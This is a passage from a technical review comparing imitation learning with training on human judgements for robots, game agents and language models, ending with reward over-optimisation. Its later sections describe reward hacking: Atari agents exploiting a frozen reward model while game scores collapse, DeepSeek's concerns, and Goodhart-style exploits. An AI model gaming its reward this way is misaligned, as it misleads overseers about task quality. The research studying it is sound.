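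The RL-100 robots could also outperform the person they had copied. When pushing a T-shaped block into position, the robot succeeded 20 times in the time the expert demonstrator took to succeed 17 times. However, this was the task whose reward came from a formula. In the other seven tasks, the operator's signal determined success, but the researchers added small penalties for slow and jerky movement. People's judgement that a task was complete was therefore only part of what made the robots efficient.

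A key press is practical when success is obvious and someone can watch every attempt. Across the eight tasks, people recorded 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours, and the robots then made about 7,000 practice attempts over 85 hours. A reward model is more useful when an agent makes too many attempts for people to watch, or when raters care how it completes the task as well as whether it does.

### Learning from the moment of a takeover

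An operator usually takes over because the robot has begun to go wrong. If the attempt then succeeds, ordinary RL gives some of the credit to all the earlier steps, including the robot's mistake. PACT is designed to withhold credit from the mistake.

PACT first locates the mistake with a small network that estimates progress from camera images and the robot's position. This network learns from 20 demonstrations, on the assumption that progress rises steadily from start to finish. If the estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch of the attempt as suspect.

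PACT then compares two predicted values at the moment of takeover: one for the operator's action $a^h$ and one for an action $a^\pi$ sampled from the robot's policy. The size of the correction is

$$A=\max\left[Q(s,a^\pi)-Q(s,a^h),\,0\right]$$

Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.7 for the robot's action and 0.5 for the operator's. This contradicts the operator's choice, so PACT lowers the training targets for the suspect steps by up to 0.2, the difference between the two values. It deducts the full amount from the last suspect step and only 5% of it from the first, because an early step is less likely to have caused the takeover. A separate loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own.

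PACT reached 90% success at fitting a block into a hole after 30 minutes of training. It reached 60% without the deductions and 80% without the separate loss. The largest gain over the baseline was in assembly, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. Across all five tasks, the share of steps the operator controlled fell from 47% to 32%, so the better results did not come from more human help.

The baseline, HIL-SERL, already used demonstrations, RL and takeovers, so the 24.5-point gain measures the benefit of treating takeovers as preferences, not how far PACT would beat a cloned policy. PACT's value predictions for suspect steps were too low, while the baseline's were too high, and PACT's errors were larger in four of the five tasks. PACT therefore probably helps by steering the robot away from those steps rather than by predicting their value more accurately.

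*OHP-RL* (2026) also interprets takeovers as preferences. In its tests on three tasks with a Franka robot arm, the robot learned faster and needed less intervention. One task was to press a bell, which the robot could do safely only by approaching from above. An operator's takeovers can distinguish that approach from a riskier one, while a reward based only on ringing the bell would not.

### The gain in language models

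Early language-model results compared RL directly with supervised fine-tuning, the text version of BC. Stiennon and colleagues first trained models to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, then trained some of them further with RL on human feedback. When people compared the models' summaries with the Reddit users' own, they preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times larger 43% of the time.

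Ouyang and colleagues found a similar gain across a much wider range of requests. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised baseline's about 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of one group of contractors. The paper's best-known result, that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, is less relevant here because that GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on demonstrations. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of imitation and RL.

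WebGPT is closer to the game and robot agents, because it searched the web and chose pages to read before it answered. Nakano and colleagues used the same reward model to train the cloned policy with RL and, separately, to pick the best of 64 answers from the cloned policy (best-of-n). People preferred the RL policy's answers to the cloned policy's 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-n was little better than best-of-n alone.

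Sampling 64 answers let the system visit many more pages and judge in hindsight what it had found. The reward model had also been trained mostly on answers from cloned and best-of-n policies, which may have made its scores less reliable for the RL policy. However, best-of-n requires the system to produce 64 answers to every question, while an RL policy can produce one.

Raters also preferred the best-of-n system's answers to those of the human demonstrators it had learned from 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Much of WebGPT's improvement therefore came from having a good reward model, and RL was only one way to use it.

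### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

Language-model developers now use a lot of RL in which a program checks the outcome, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on code. These checks have partly replaced reward models, but laboratories' reports from 2025 show that developers still used reward models for tasks without such checks.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with both automatic checks and learned reward models. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using programs that checked its answers and their format. It avoided neural reward models for this reasoning training because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking at large scale and retraining them would take extra resources. For R1, a later RL stage combined automatic checks on reasoning tasks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on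 general requests. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a similar division. In the general RL stage, the team used rules where it could write them and had a language model grade answers where a reference existed. For open-ended requests without a reference answer, it trained a reward model on human preferences. Much of the training in mathematics and code used rewards from programs.

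Agents in virtual worlds can also use both kinds of reward. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays several commercial video games using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It is a version of the language model Gemini, fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing. It then practised tasks whose completion a program could check, for example by reading text on the screen. People did not score each attempt, but they still chose what the agent should learn, because they had suggested most of these tasks after exploring the games.

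SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human performance on the games in its training data. The gain over SIMA 1 cannot all be attributed to RL, because the two agents also differ in their underlying model and their data. Fine-tuning as a whole was clearly essential. Without it, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on completed 3.2% of the tasks, and a larger one completed 7%.

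### When a model replaces the rater

The SIMA team then used a Gemini model to evaluate the agent's play in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was not in the training data. The model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of pairs of attempts. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, with no new human demonstrations.

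At first, the agent reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same Gemini-based judge supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may reflect behaviour that Gemini rates highly but a person would not.

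A second experiment gives evidence that does not depend on Gemini's scores. Gemini also chose the practice tasks, and the researchers then instructed the trained agent by hand to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. Within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had. This shows that a model's judgements can help teach an agent useful skills in a new game, but not how well human judgements would have worked in their place.

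SIMA 2's practice in *ASKA* required much less human labour than training the reward model for DeepMind's earlier house agent, for which raters made 5.1 million marks. For SIMA 2, DeepMind used raters' preferences to calibrate a set of instructions. People still supplied the original demonstrations, and five raters judged each video in tests that no program could score.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained reward models for robots without human ratings. They took videos of people, real robots and simulated robots from 24 datasets and sampled 11 evenly spaced frames from each video, from start to finish. Each frame's position in its video served as its progress label. They used these labels to train versions of an existing vision-language model to estimate progress, recognise completed tasks and decide which of two frames was closer to the goal.

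In simulation, RL on the progress scores raised a cloned policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%. RL on the simulator's true reward raised it to 60.7%, so the learned reward produced about two-thirds of the gain from the true reward. However, each result came from one trained policy tested with five random seeds, and the scores varied by two to three points between seeds, so a gain of 3.3 points is too small to be convincing.

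The results on real robots were clearer, although these experiments used imitation instead of RL. The robots attempted each task 60 times with the cloned policy, and the progress model scored sampled frames from each attempt. The researchers then trained the policy to copy the better attempts, repeating the best ones and discarding the worst. They also tried scoring the attempts with the original vision-language model, which had not been trained on video progress.

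| Task | Cloned policy | Original model as judge | Trained progress model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from its box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The trained judge improved performance on all four tasks, whereas the original model reduced it on two. A general-purpose model can therefore judge one task very well and another badly enough to make performance worse. Wu and colleagues did not compare either judge with a person choosing which of the same attempts to copy, so the effect of replacing the human rater on performance remains unknown.

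Human judgement enters their reward model only through the videos, whose makers decided what to do and how to do it. The model cannot learn from the order of frames that one successful attempt was more careful or hygienic than another. The toast-plating robot got that information from named preferences.

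## Why can training on judgements beat imitation?

The oldest explanation for the weakness of imitation is that mistakes compound. One mistake can take a cloned policy into a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely, so imitation should get weaker as tasks get longer.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and earns nothing more after its first error. That error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

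$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}=0.37$, so 63% of attempts contain an error. If the first error causes that step and all later steps to be lost, the average loss is 37 steps. The average would be one step if each error affected only its own step. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the average loss from 4.9 steps to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

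This calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered tasks in which an expert could take over after any mistake and limit the resulting loss to $u$. A policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ then loses at most $uH\varepsilon$, or five steps in the first example if $u$ is 5. This bound requires the policy to have that error rate in the situations it reaches itself, but cloning trains it only in situations the expert reaches.

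Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the agent act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the agent reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. They tested it on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by the expert did not help the cloned policy, because they were all similar and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its play never showed how to get unstuck.

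Reinforcement learning on a reward model also trains the agent in situations it reaches itself. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need anyone to supply the right action. If the reward model scores getting unstuck as progress, the agent can learn to do it by trial and error.

### When the length of the task does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable. They analysed behavioural cloning (BC) with its usual loss, known as log loss. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the cloned policy's shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

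$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\hat\pi$ the cloned one, $n$ the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $R$ the largest total reward an attempt can earn. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 demonstrations, 1,000 candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of $R$, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

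The proof counts whole attempts instead of single errors. An attempt loses no reward if the agent never departs from the expert's choices, and at most $R$ if it does. Until the first departure, the agent and the expert are in the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same along the agent's path as along the expert's. Training with log loss fits the probabilities of whole trajectories, and $n$ demonstrations are enough to limit the share of attempts with any departure. The error rate per step must therefore fall as tasks get longer, whereas the quadratic calculation held it fixed.

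The result depends on three conditions:

- The candidate policies include the expert's own.
- The total reward does not grow with the length of the task. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $H$ and the bound on the loss grows linearly.
- The policy uses the same weights at every step, as neural networks normally do. With separate weights for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and quadratic growth can return. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case for such policies, even if it can question the expert.

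Human demonstrators often don't meet these conditions. People vary in what they do, and when an expert's actions vary, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $H^2$. People may also use memory or knowledge that the agent lacks, in which case no candidate policy matches theirs.

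Foster and colleagues found no significant growth in loss with length for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game *Beamrider*. In both tests, the imitator had the same architecture as the neural network it copied, so a perfect copy was possible. In a third test, which involved closing nested brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the loss grew.

Robots raise a further problem because their actions are continuous. The bound relies on the policy matching the expert's actions exactly, but an arm that moves 10.01 cm instead of 10 cm has not matched them. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally settles after a disturbance. The proof constructs two systems that a learner cannot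 distinguish using the demonstrations. Corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other, so a policy that copies the expert well must fail in at least one.

The exponential result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In simulation, errors grew less with diffusion policies, which turn random noise into actions, and even less when the policy committed to several actions at a time. Plain cloning can also avoid the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also describes Foster and colleagues' setting as ill-suited to continuous control. But Foster and colleagues' walking robot had continuous actions and showed no exponential growth in errors, so such growth is a worst case rather than the rule.

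### The demonstrator's ceiling

Even if the shortfall is zero, the agent only equals the expert, who may be far from the best possible.

Suppose the demonstrators build towers carefully half the time, with 80% success, and hurriedly the other half, with 40% success. An agent that imitates them perfectly succeeds 60% of the time. If raters' judgements teach the agent to build carefully every time, it succeeds 80% of the time without doing anything the demonstrators didn't do. This is better than their average but no better than their careful attempts.

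To beat the demonstrator's best performance, the agent has to try something new, and a rater has to recognise that it is better. This happened in *Enduro*, where the agent's average score was higher than the demonstrator's best score.

Raters also limit what an agent can learn, since it cannot learn to prefer the better of two attempts if its judge cannot tell them apart. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes this argument and simulates best-of-n selection. When a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates gave 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have given. An imperfect judge can still be useful, at least for choosing among candidates that were not produced to exploit its mistakes.

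### Why not fit the policy to the judgements directly?

The limit that the demonstrator's skill places on imitation is a reason to collect judgements, but not a reason to train a reward model on them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model contains no information about raters' preferences beyond the judgements used to train it. Using it to score new answers doesn't add any. Fitting the policy directly to the judgements would therefore seem simpler, with no loss of information.

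A policy can serve as its own reward model if the score of a text $\tau$ is the log-probability that the policy gives it:

$$r_\pi(\tau)=\ln\pi(\tau)=\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. The widely used method DPO (direct preference optimisation) does this but measures each probability relative to the starting policy.

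Swamy and colleagues prove that the direct and two-stage routes lead to the same policy under the following assumptions:

- The available reward models can express exactly the same scores as the available policies.
- Both routes use the same comparisons, and every optimisation finds the exact optimum, which is unique.
- The RL stage maximises reward plus entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's behaviour is, without a penalty for leaving a starting policy.

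The proof has two steps. First, both routes minimise the same loss over the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same function. If $\hat\pi$ is the directly fitted policy, the reward model must be $\hat r(\tau)=\ln\hat\pi(\tau)$. Second, substituting this reward into the RL objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\ln\hat\pi(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\ln\pi(\tau)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

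The highest possible value is zero, which only $\pi=\hat\pi$ reaches. RL therefore returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and raters prefer the first 80% of the time. Direct fitting assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A reward model scores them $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ apart, and RL with the entropy bonus turns that difference back into the same probabilities.

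A second theorem gives the same equivalence between DPO and RL with a KL penalty, provided the available policies include the best ones. A third theorem is about imitation by training a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. In one version of this method, the average update is identical to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### Judging can be easier to learn than doing

In practice, the two-stage route works better. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained every policy with DPO, so only the training data differed. Offline training used a fixed set of about 93,000 human comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst.

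Online training had the higher win rate when GPT-4o judged the results. The gap was 10 to 12 percentage points in the experiments that varied the number of comparisons. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a policy that had already finished offline training. The researchers then tested several rival explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training involves more updates | Give offline training a second pass through its data | Online training stayed ahead |
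| Online training stays closer to the starting policy | Use the same form of penalty in both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make a good policy easier to find | Nearly triple the data for online training by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between one policy's summaries | Online training still improved the offline policy |
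| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | Compare accuracy on familiar text | They were more accurate there too, which left the cause unexplained |

These tests do not completely rule out the rival explanations, but they suggest that something else contributes. The researchers propose that a good judge is often simpler than a good performer. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler rules, limited data will produce a better judge than performer. RL then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple judge.

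If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as doing. The researchers first tested this with summaries of only two words, where online training improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They then replaced the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the policy's summary. Computing this score requires the human-written summary, and a policy that had it could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so improvement was still possible.

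The ROUGE-L result is more convincing than the one from two-word summaries, because limiting summaries to two words also leaves less room for errors to compound and for quality to vary. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good as one of the policy's size at choosing the best of several summaries, which further supports the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

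In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account. They prove that a policy used as a reward model can rank answers correctly without learning to produce good ones. This counts against one possible explanation for why such policies predicted preferences less accurately than separate reward models in Swamy and colleagues' tests, namely that the policies have to learn the harder task of producing good answers. If a policy's score for an answer $y$ is $\beta\ln[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, it can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as under $\pi_0$. With $\delta=\beta$, an answer that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance may end up with less than three in a billion.

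They confirmed this by training a language model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Used as a reward model, the policy ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet it never produced a correct route itself. They think policies used as reward models are usually less accurate because they depend on exact wording, so making one answer more likely may not raise the score of a paraphrase. This weakens one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation but does not explain the ROUGE-L result. The experiment also shows that a policy fitted directly to comparisons can learn to rank answers accurately without learning to produce correct ones.

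### Fresh samples, but not at every step

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how often to generate training data with the latest policy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on general requests, where an existing reward model scored them. In offline training, the starting model generated all the answers. In online training, the latest policy generated new answers for every update, while semi-online training switched to the latest policy only at intervals. They also tested GRPO, an online RL algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score for its prompt.

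| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | General requests (AlpacaEval) | General requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, and GPT-4o judged the general requests. Semi-online training came close to online training on two of the three tests. On Arena-Hard it needed more frequent switches, and reached 49.8 when switching every five updates. In mathematics, switching every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9%.

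The two papers use "offline" differently. Swamy and colleagues' online method collected all its summaries from the policy at the start of the round, then had a reward model rank them. Lanchantin and colleagues would call this method offline. The first comparison therefore shows the benefit of having a reward model label new answers, and the second shows a further benefit from updating those answers as the policy improves.

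Online training probably brings this further benefit because a better policy produces answers that the starting model rarely would, and the judge can help it choose between them. The idea that judging is simpler than doing does not easily explain the benefit, because offline and online training used the same judge. In mathematics, the checking program also supplies new information about each answer, so the puzzle about reward models does not arise there.

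### What changes when actions affect the world

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem assumes that the policy can predict exactly what each action will do. This is true of text, where an action just adds a token. A robot can't always predict whether a cup will slip, so it can learn things from practice that neither the demonstrations nor the judgements contain. Even without a reward, knowing how the environment responds helps. In Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis, it lowers the worst-case bound for copying a consistent expert over $H$ steps from a multiple of $H^2$ to a multiple of $H^{3/2}$, a factor of about 10 when $H = 100$.

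Recovery also matters more for embodied agents. A robot that puts a cup in the wrong place can pick it up again. A language model's mistakes also affect its later inputs, but it normally cannot delete a token. Swamy and colleagues therefore doubt that learning to recover explains the advantage of RL in text.

The evidence that judging is easier than doing comes mainly from summarisation. The Playhouse comparison of cloning with RL cannot test this explanation, because the cloned agent never learned from the raters' marks. Theory gives reasons to expect the explanation to apply to robots. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) cites results for a varied group of experts, where $n$ is the amount of data. The loss from imitation shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, but the error of a learned judge shrinks roughly as $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the imitation loss falls by a factor of at most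 10 and the judge's error by a factor of about 100.

Foster and colleagues also constructed two-step tasks in which the expert's behaviour is very complicated but the value of each action is easy to learn. An agent that acts for itself and sees those values can match the expert after a few episodes, while imitation needs many demonstrations. Adding the values to recorded demonstrations does not help, so in these tasks the agent needs both to see the values and to act for itself.

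Lanchantin and colleagues tested only text, but the RL-100 robots likewise made most of their progress in rounds of training on recorded attempts, before live RL began. Collecting new attempts in batches may be enough for robots too, and it is easier than updating the policy while the robot is working.

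## What happens when the agent optimises the reward model too hard?

A reward model only approximates what raters want, so an agent can raise its score either by doing the task better or by exploiting the model's errors. Reward over-optimisation means optimising a reward model so far that its score keeps rising while true quality falls. Reward hacking is a particular behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward rather than by doing the task. Ibarz and colleagues produced both in Atari games by withholding new labels from the reward model.

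### Atari agents with a frozen reward model

For each of their nine games, the researchers froze the finished reward model from their most successful training run. This model had learned from all 6,800 simulated labels. They then trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent, trained with a finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained, even though getting sensible rewards from the first step should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it did much worse, and its score from the reward model climbed during training while its game score collapsed.

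When labels kept arriving during training, the researchers saw this problem only temporarily. The game score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained mistakes, but the agent recovered. Once the agent uses an exploit often, the exploit appears in the clips the rater compares. The rater prefers other clips, and the next update to the reward model lowers the reward for the exploit.

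Neither human error nor a shortage of labels explains the collapse. The labels contained no human error, and the frozen model had learned from at least as many labels as the updated models had at any point in training. But freezing the model meant both that the agent's own play went unlabelled and that its reward function stopped changing. A reward function that changes every 100,000 steps may be hard to exploit for long, even if the updates aren't based on the agent's recent play. Updating the reward model with labels on a different agent's play would have separated the two effects.

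Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to imprecisely timed rewards. Each label covers a clip of 25 steps, so the reward model can predict the label well even if it gives the reward slightly too early or too late. If some of the reward for collecting a key arrives as the agent approaches it, the agent could earn more by approaching repeatedly than by picking the key up. The Playhouse reward partly protects against this because it depends on changes in utility, so backing away would cancel most of the gain.

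### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the behaviour it scores highest. Suppose the model overrates attempts as often as it underrates them. Among many attempts of similar quality, the highest-scoring one is probably overrated. Choosing by score therefore selects for overrated attempts as well as good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the apparent gain is real in the simplest case. Let $X$ be an attempt's true quality and $Z$ an independent error, so that the reward model's score is $\hat X=X+Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected quality of an attempt with score $\hat x$ is

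$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting quality from score. It equals the covariance of quality and score, which is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, divided by the variance of the score. If the standard deviation of the errors is half that of quality, the fraction is $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$, so an attempt that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1.6 points above average.

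Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It makes the score overstate quality, but a higher score still always means higher expected quality, because the fraction is always positive. For example, if quality and error both have a variance of 1, choosing the best of 10 attempts raises the average score by 2.2 and average quality by 1.1, while choosing the best of 1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3.

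Quality falls only if the reward model makes a different kind of error. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and outscores every ordinary attempt, although it is no better than average. The highest-scoring of 10 attempts is an exploit only 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 is one 63% of the time. If we add these exploits to the previous example, the average quality of the highest-scoring attempt is about 1.1 for 10 attempts, 1.6 for 100, 0.8 for 1,000 and almost zero for 10,000.

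Exploits can also come from behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may reward length without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They call this extremal Goodhart, and expect it to be the main reason that quality eventually falls.

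### An artificial gold standard

To measure how quality rises and then falls, researchers need many accurate judgements of policies at different stages of optimisation, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its score as the true measure of quality and called it the gold reward.

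The policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, had already learned to imitate the InstructGPT demonstrations. It wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held back 10% of them for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxy reward is the score from one of these smaller models.

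They then optimised the proxy reward using either reinforcement learning (RL) or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward. The RL runs used PPO, most without a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling drew $n$ answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy reward.

The distance between the optimised policy and the starting one is their KL divergence, which has an exact formula for best-of-n. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Keeping the best of $n$ makes that answer $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, because the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers. For the best of $n$, the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so

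$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac1n\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 10 answers moves the policy 1.4 nats from where it started, the best of 64, which WebGPT used, moves it 3.2, and the best of 1,000 moves it 5.9. The distance grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of answers sampled, so even the best of 60,000 is 10 nats from the starting policy.

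The trend is smooth only when averaged over many questions, and the effect on a single question can be erratic. In one example from the paper, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and the proxy had 12 million parameters. Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold reward was back up to 0.55.

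### The two laws and their peaks

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with the starting policy at 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality first improves, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation later reduces it. Both coefficients vary with the method and the reward model.

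The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak and its height are

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

A caption in the paper's appendix gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.25. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per question. The gold reward would return to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per question, so extreme over-optimisation by best-of-n would take a great deal of computation.

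For RL, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=d^*\left[\alpha-\beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)\right]=\beta d^*$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$. The gold reward peaks at 1.79 when $d=e^{1.5}=4.48$, or about 20 nats. It falls back to zero when $\ln d=\alpha/\beta=2.5$, which is $d=12.2$, or about 148 nats. At that point the policy is no better than the imitation policy it started from, though its proxy reward may be the highest yet.

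Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, a modest improvement in the reward model can move the peak a long way. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the best gold reward from 1.79 to 2.24.

The best-of-n law is better supported than the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, and the prediction held. For RL, they fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen all the data when they chose the formula. The RL law also has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. A version with a finite slope there predicted the later data much less accurately.

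Both laws describe the gold reward, which a team training on real human judgements cannot measure. A formula for the proxy reward, which the team can measure, would be more useful for spotting the peak, but the researchers found no satisfactory one. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$ and did not show when the gold reward began to fall.

### What moves the peak

A larger reward model delayed and softened the fall. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For RL, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ decreased as the reward model grew. Under the RL law, then, a larger reward model improves the agent only by weakening over-optimisation.

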